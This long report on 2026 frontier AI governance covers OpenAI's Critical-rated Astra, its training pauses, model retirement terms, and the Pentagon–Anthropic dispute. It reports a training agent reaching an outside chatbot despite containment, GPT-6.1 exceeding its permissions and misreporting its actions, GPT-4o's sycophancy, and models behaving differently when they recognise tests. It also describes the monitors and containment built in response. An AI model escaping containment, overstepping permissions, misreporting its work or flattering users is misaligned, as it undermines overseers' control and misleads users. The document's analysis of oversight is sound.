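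On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

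OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. When tested with requests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

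A score of zero is impressive, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this as a continuing problem. It also reports that, surprisingly, models in one study that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The planted-target result could therefore be wrong in either direction, though OpenAI found that models with better scores tended to behave better in practice.

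OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient under its framework and began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. It said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. It gave the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access to come through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems.

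OpenAI warned operators that it expected its monitors on the ordinary version of Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user could review the action and continue. If a company called the model from its own software, the task would stop, so an operator running Astra overnight would need to plan for interruptions.

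### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its own research, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate halt to research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company restarted these runs one by one, once it judged each safe.

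OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended, so rivals had no chance to match it.

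The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This time OpenAI told the public during the pause.

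The Japanese outlet also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The monitoring worked as OpenAI had described, but staff probably responded more slowly than its August rules allowed. Those rules gave staff 30 minutes for a top-priority alert, so if this was one, they overran the limit by about two hours.

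OpenAI wrote in August that these pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited its pause as a safety decision made despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These losses and delays make the pauses better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and even a careless company might stop in that position to avoid further damage and lawsuits. A pause that didn't follow an incident would be stronger evidence of a developer's restraint.

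InfoCom reports that Anthropic says it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and that it made this decision independently of any security incident.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the GPT-6.1 decision

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model released 25 days earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, since a model that gives up at every obstacle stays within its instructions but gets little done. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models.

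The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra in both areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The newspaper also reported that GPT-6.1 was not one of the models involved in the September training pause.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm from a Critical model, including harm from the model's own misbehaviour. GPT-6.1 was presumably Critical, like its predecessor Astra, and its disregard for limits would have weakened the argument for releasing it. However, Jain did not claim that a release would risk severe harm, and the framework does not limit how often a model may exceed its instructions or misreport its work.

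OpenAI's separate compliance framework is closer in subject. It defines loss of control partly as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that carries on without permission arguably fits this description, but the definition only identifies a risk and does not specify how much of this behavior OpenAI would tolerate.

The best clue came four weeks before the decision, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* listed Astra's respect for its authorised scope among the reasons the model was safe to release. A careful reader could infer that a successor with a worse record might be held back. But OpenAI had not promised that each model would behave at least as well as the last, or said how large a decline would stop a release.

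OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day, 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These were early guidelines about training, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into firm practice. No one could have used them to predict whether GPT-6.1 would be released.

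A reader could therefore have predicted what OpenAI would look at, but not what it would decide. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's restraint, since a careless company might also hold back a product that misleads its customers. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra remained available and the company hoped to build later models from the same base.

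Still, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC described the decision as a rare case of a major developer pulling a new release over safety concerns. It quoted Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who called the decision a welcome sign but argued that government-approved regulators should also verify safety.

The next decision of this kind should be somewhat easier to predict. OpenAI later produced GPT-6.2, and its system cards cover tests of whether a model bypasses restrictions, misleads users about obstacles or exceeds its permissions. These behaviors are very close to the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1. But OpenAI says it bases its decisions on much broader evidence than test scores, so a published result will not settle whether it releases a model.

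### GPT-6 Cyber and the reviews between stages

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. It rated the model Critical and offered it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. The same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in that tier. CNA reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

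On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews that cover both the model and its safeguards and treat research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

Research takes place in isolated systems without access to the live internet. OpenAI does not trust a model's alignment at this stage, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says the controls are strict because the models have not finished their safety training, they take a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually, and researchers sometimes run them on a scale that ordinary customers would not. In one mathematics project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together.

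Before employees can use a model for everyday work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. For example, it replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. OpenAI regards the start of employee use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

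For a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also commissions outside testing and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it looks for customers who misuse the model, including those who copy its abilities by training another model on its answers.

Restricting access to a model during a staged release is of little use if someone can reproduce the model. OpenAI tested how easily attackers could extract hidden reasoning that would help them do so. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an average success rate of 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The first figure suggests that the September limits on Astra were less secure than they looked.

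OpenAI has also built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would not necessarily have helped much in September, when a person was examining the problem within about 18 minutes but the work continued for more than two hours. The system now also stops the work automatically if it detects a research model on the internet, which is a more relevant change.

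IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports OpenAI's view that preparing safety cases slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them. Operators therefore have reason to treat the release date of any new OpenAI model as provisional.

Outsiders can do little yet to check the reviews. In November OpenAI let in staff from four research organisations as "embedded assessors", but the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that their access is very narrow and excludes the company's internal messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

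### Rules and decisions

The table separates what a published rule required from what a company or government decided at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected defenders | Anthropic's decision about this model |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order from the Commerce Department |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Decision after an incident |
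| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new controls | Published rule on Critical models, applied early |
| 1 September | OpenAI reports stronger safeguards for Astra before release | Published rule on Critical models |
| 3 September | OpenAI keeps Astra's advanced hacking functions for testers | OpenAI's choice of safeguard under that rule |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | Decision after an incident |
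| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No clear published standard |
| 5 November | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers | OpenAI's choice of safeguard under the rule on Critical models |

The main thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned chemical and biological weapons and automated research, so a model's hacking ability alone does not appear to have triggered any duty to restrict it. Anthropic was more cautious in April than its published rules required. That is reassuring about its judgement at the time, but it gives readers no reason to expect Anthropic to treat the next model the same way.

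OpenAI's rule on Critical models did influence how it handled Astra. Anyone who had read the rule could have predicted that OpenAI would tighten security during development and delay the release until it was satisfied with the safeguards, but not how long this would take (27 days from the warning to the first customers) or who the first customers would be. Most of the details that operators care about depend on OpenAI's judgement of which safeguards are sufficient.

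### What a restriction reveals

A developer can hardly explain why it is restricting a model without describing what the model can do. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, it also revealed to rivals and attackers that a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system. Attackers then knew what capability to wait for, and a rival may try harder to reach a goal once it knows the goal is achievable. OpenAI had a Critical model by September, although nothing suggests that it needed Anthropic's announcement to build it.

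Defenders can use the same information. On 4 September, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which treated Astra's rating as a reason for technology organisations to prepare for a change in AI-driven attacks. Thai administrators could act on this without access to Astra. The warnings were probably worth giving, since rivals would soon have learned of these abilities anyway and defenders need time to repair their systems.

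One objection to selective access is that it favours large customers. A bank or software company inside Project Glasswing can find and repair flaws in its software months before a competitor outside it. Launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic answers that the partners run infrastructure on which billions of people depend, and that it will share what it learns with the whole industry. This works well for shared software, because a repair to Linux protects every company that installs it, but it does little for a small bank with software of its own.

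Defenders outside the United States have a stronger complaint. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and after the June suspension Mythos 5 initially came back only for American organisations. The government was responsible for some of this, as Anthropic had not chosen to exclude foreigners. The developers can also respond that they report flaws to the software's maintainers. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it had disclosed 304 critical findings in Linux, along with proposed repairs. Foreign users benefit from those repairs, but they still cannot use the model to look for flaws in their own power grids or hospitals.

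This caution could also be marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2. It warned about Astra less than a week after advertising the model's mathematical ability, and said it did so to be transparent with the public and the security community. The hacking ability is hard to dismiss as hype, because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, classified 81 of the flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber as high severity and has begun releasing fixes.

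That confirms what the model can do, but it does not show why OpenAI restricted it. A developer could sincerely want to prevent harm and also want the publicity. Publicity is a less likely motive for the GPT-6.1 decision, because OpenAI was drawing attention to a model misreporting its own work, which would impress few customers.

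## Changes to models already in use

A developer can change how a hosted model behaves without changing its name. The Pentagon raised this possibility in its dispute with Anthropic, but it affects any company that builds a product on a hosted model. Such a company's main protections are snapshots and retirement notices, but neither protects it fully.

### What a snapshot fixes

A service such as ChatGPT combines a model's weights with instructions, filters and software, each of which the developer can change separately. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o by May 2025, all under the same name. An operator that calls a dated snapshot avoids such updates, but not all other changes.

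| Part of the service | What a change can do | Does a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter knowledge, skill and tone | Yes |
| System prompt | Alter tone or the subjects a model avoids | No, but operators who write their own prompt control that part |
| Filters | Block or interrupt requests that used to work | No |
| Routing | Send a request to a different model | No |
| Settings and interface | Make answers more varied, or make a request fail | Only partly |
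| Serving software | Introduce errors although the weights are the same | No |

Routing became a normal part of ChatGPT with GPT-5. A router analyses each query and chooses between a reasoning model and a faster, less capable one (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If OpenAI adjusts the router, a user can get worse answers even though the models have not changed. Routing can also affect operators who have chosen a specific model. For example, OpenAI redirected some high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

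Developers can also remove settings. Operators often use a setting called temperature to make a model's answers less varied, which makes tests easier to repeat. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed this setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. A request that includes it now returns an error, and Anthropic advises operators to guide the model through the prompt instead.

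Serving software caused a less visible problem in 2025. In a September post-mortem, Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. Using a fixed snapshot of the model would not have protected anyone, because the faults were in the infrastructure that served it. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts.

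An operator also cannot work out a model's current behaviour from the developer's description of how it should behave. OpenAI revised its public description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. CNA reports that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

### How much notice operators get

The minimum notice that providers give before removing a model varies widely. The table compares the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 for their APIs (the interfaces through which other companies' software calls a model) with those of DigitalOcean, a cloud platform that resells access to models.

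| Provider | Ordinary minimum | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; possibly less for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Some partner clouds set their own dates |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's dates for commercial models |

As of late 2025, Google promised in its Gemini API documentation to give two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model or switching the model behind a name ending in "latest". Operators who use such a name get new models automatically, so every upgrade changes a product already in use.

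An insurer that needs three months to test its claims-sorting tool on a new model has enough time if it gets six months' notice of a retirement. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so an insurer using Claude has to start testing a replacement before Anthropic announces the retirement. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually about a year after release. The insurer can plan around that date and treat the 60-day notice as a final warning.

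Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period for retiring models. It lists eleven retirement notices between September 2024 and November 2026, and the shortest gave 60 days. The four notices from January to October 2025 gave between 76 and 189 days, but the six since then gave between 60 and 62.

An earliest retirement date does not guarantee uninterrupted access. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5 is 9 June 2027, but customers lost access to the model for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of the US government's order.

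OpenAI's record is more mixed. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, and six months for GPT-5.3-Codex when its rules required only three. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. These are neither previews nor obviously specialised models, so operators could reasonably have expected six months. OpenAI's terms allow a faster schedule for safety or compliance, but it cites neither reason in its retirement list, and unless one applied, it broke its own rule.

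OpenAI has also changed its notice rule. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not include image models among those with a three-month minimum notice period. On 10 November OpenAI gave users of gpt-image-2 three months' notice, and by 18 November it had added image models to that group. An operator who adopted gpt-image-2 in the summer could have expected six months' notice. A notice rule is more useful if the developer applies it to every model released while the rule was in force, even if the developer later shortens the period for new models.

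The recommended replacement can also change while an operator is testing it. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. In April, it advised users of one speech model to move to a version from December 2025, then announced on 1 October that this version would shut down in January.

### GPT-4o's faulty update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

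Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the launch but had no test for it in its deployment evaluations. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because its other evaluations and a small trial with users had gone well.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it did with other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised broader evaluations and more opportunities for users to test models before deployment. It also said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

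There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise on testing. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, included a sycophancy evaluation on which the model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of how the model reported its work, which fits the promise to let behaviour block a launch. Anyone who remembered that promise would have had another clue to the decision.

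Outsiders cannot fully check the promise to announce every update. OpenAI publishes release notes for its models, but readers cannot tell from them whether the company has left something out.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025) observed that there was no deprecation period. When a consumer account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Many users objected, and Sam Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By 12 August, all paying subscribers had it by default, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice".

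Companies using the models through the API were not affected. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company did not "currently plan" to retire older models in the API and would warn developers if that changed. The following month, OpenAI announced dates for shutting down several old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots. The announcement did not contradict the spokesperson's statement, which covered only current plans, but an operator would have been wrong to treat that statement as a long-term assurance.

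On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 included some of the warmth and creative abilities people liked in GPT-4o. With ChatGPT's audience, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast interview with Altman.

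Fifteen days is hard to describe as plenty of notice. OpenAI gives API customers about as much for preview models, which it advises them not to use for critical work. The company could evidently have given GPT-4o's users longer, since later in 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, both of which, like GPT-4o, had limited usage. OpenAI could argue that subscribers had known since August that GPT-4o might go, and that keeping a rarely used model running is expensive.

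Higher-priced ChatGPT plans also gave customers little certainty about how long they could keep using a model. Business customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI offers large organisations and universities some older models, but only for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

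API customers got considerably more warning. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI gave 91 days' notice that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that resembled the one in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. Dated snapshots of GPT-4o remained available for months afterwards. Customers therefore had very different assurances about the same model depending on how they accessed it.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement about its development and any preferences it has about future models. It acknowledges that retiring models inconveniences users, interrupts research and may raise concerns about the models' welfare. It hopes to make past models available again at some point, but has given no date. An operator whose product depends on a retired Claude model still has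 to replace it, because the operator cannot run the preserved weights.

### xAI's promise to publish its prompts

Changes to a system prompt take effect immediately and require no retraining, so they are easy to make without much review. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

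The arrangement failed within two months. In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI had published the instruction, outsiders could read it and see when the company removed it.

xAI's own explanation, on 12 July, focused on something else. It said that an update to code that ran before the model had reintroduced old instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model.

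xAI had therefore kept part of its promise on publication, and this helped people investigate. The promised review did not prevent the harmful instructions from reaching users, and the monitoring team did not stop the behaviour quickly. Publishing a prompt also provides limited protection if other code can add instructions to it. An operator would learn more from a dated record of every instruction the model receives, with the name or role of whoever approved each change.

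### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

An operator can lose access to a model even when the developer has no plan to retire it. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but refused to provide any new models during that period. The notice period protected Cursor's existing features but not its ability to compete, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later.

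Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Users could still have reached OpenAI's models through Cursor with their own accounts or through another company's cloud. Cursor was fairly well protected because it already offered models from several developers.

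The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then Cursor had been renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and adds protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

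Neither company published those protections or the financial terms, so it is hard to know what resolved the dispute. If OpenAI's original concern was sincere, the new protections could explain the reversal. But SpaceX is also a competitor, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI did not want to abandon a popular coding tool while seeking revenue before a stock market listing. Any customer that moved its developers to another model before the November deadline did so unnecessarily, though it could not have known this at the time.

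OpenAI's published notice periods would not have helped anyone predict this dispute, because they apply when OpenAI retires a model rather than when a customer loses access. The ownership clause was in a private contract, so companies that used Cursor had no reason to know about it until OpenAI invoked it.

### Detecting changes that nobody announces

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known early attempt to measure changes to models already in use. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. On questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

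Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that it measured behaviour rather than capability. The study's original version tested the models only on prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so the score fell sharply even though neither model was working out the answer. Much of the programming result arose because the newer model put formatting marks around its code, which the researchers counted as a failure.

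The objection is right about capability, but a change that leaves a model equally capable can still justify a warning to operators. If a company's software sends a model's code directly to another program, the extra marks can break the product just as bad code can. Chen and his colleagues also compared versions that OpenAI had made available under separate dates, so their results are a good argument for using snapshots but weaker evidence of hidden changes within one.

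Later methods test for any change in a model's outputs, whether or not the answers have become worse. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected repeated answers to the same prompts from two sources and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs different from those of the weights Meta had released. The method requires a trusted reference, which for an open-weight model can be a copy of the released weights. For a closed model, an operator would have to save a large set of answers at the start and compare later answers with them.

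*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues (2025), describes a cheaper method for detecting changes to a model. Before producing each fragment of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible fragment. The researchers repeatedly requested a single fragment and tracked the average probabilities over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the developer discloses the probabilities, and many do not.

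A sensitive test can also flag harmless changes, such as new hardware that slightly alters the numbers. Operators can use one as a cheap early warning, then test the model on their own tasks to find out whether anything important has changed.

### How many test cases an operator needs

Suppose an operator tests a model on a set of tasks with known answers. The model got 90% of them right last month and gets 85% right now. Whether this is a real decline depends largely on how many tasks are in the set.

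With 500 independent cases before and another 500 after, the uncertainty in the difference is:

standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.021

The drop of 0.05 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the model had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time, so the operator has good reason to investigate.

With 100 cases each time, the standard error rises to about 0.047 and the same drop is only 1.1 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the operator cannot tell whether the model has changed.

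Even with 500 cases, an operator will miss some real declines. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% and the operator investigates only drops of at least two standard errors, it will notice the decline about two times in three. Detecting a fall of one percentage point equally reliably would take roughly 11,000 cases each time.

Reusing the same cases usually makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 500 cases, the model now fails 35 that it used to pass and passes 10 that it used to fail. The net loss is still 25 cases, or five percentage points. If the 45 changed results were equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the net change would be about √45, or 6.7 cases. The loss is now 3.7 standard errors, because the unchanged cases no longer add noise.

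An operator that tests every week also has to allow for false alarms. If it investigates every difference of at least two standard errors, it can expect two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged model. With a threshold of three, it can expect about one every seven years, but it will miss more small declines. A company might therefore use two standard errors to trigger a second test and three to switch models.

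These calculations don't identify the cause, but the operator can narrow it down by running the same cases on an older snapshot, if one is still available. If performance has fallen on both snapshots, that suggests a change in the operator's own software or in something the snapshots share, such as a filter. Because this comparison requires access to the old model, operators have a practical reason to test the replacement well before the old model is retired.

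### How operators plan around the terms

Many companies use a model through an intermediary, which may withdraw it before the developer does. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant 35 days' notice that it would drop Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 on its own API until August, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for December.

Retirement dates can vary confusingly even within one cloud. An answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, gives 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for Standard deployments of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot on Azure, and 1 October for several other deployment types. OpenAI's retirement date for the same snapshot on its own API is 14 January 2027. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

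Intermediaries also pass on retirement notices. When Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the automation company Make warned customers that any workflow using either model would fail after 15 June. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* lists the replacements, but customers had to review their own workflows. A small business that had automated its invoices and forgotten which model it used could easily have discovered the problem only when the invoices stopped.

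Large customers can negotiate for more. OpenAI offers some of them dedicated capacity so they can keep running a model after its public shutdown. The Cursor case suggests that a contract should also cover changes of ownership, access to new models during a notice period, and help moving to another supplier. European law separately entitles companies that build on a model to some documentation from its developer. Whatever the contract provides, an operator is safer if it has already tested a model from a second developer, because a court can award damages for a lost service but is unlikely to restore it quickly.

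In 2011, long before banks used language models, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told them to validate and monitor the models they relied on, including those bought from vendors, and to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. A bank following that advice would validate a new snapshot before moving to it, and would find 60 days uncomfortably short.

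Medical devices are more strictly controlled, and a manufacturer may need regulatory approval before it makes a significant change. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and their possible effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. But a manufacturer cannot include a change that its supplier has not announced. A company building a diagnostic tool on a hosted model would therefore want either a fixed snapshot with guaranteed access for at least as long as its next approval might take, or an open-weight model that it can keep and run itself.

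## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military had protections that most operators of hosted models lack, including a version of Claude that did not change and the right to refuse any replacement, but it still had a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

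### The contract and the two limits

Most of the undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with other dangers.

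At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a new term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

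On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

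Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws the same day.

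### Who controls a deployed model

Two days before that email, Michael had written a four-page memo that became the sole analysis behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its limits. He also warned that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

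Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a sworn declaration that described how a model reaches classified systems:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and its answers to prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
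4. Once in use, the model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
5. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests and approval.

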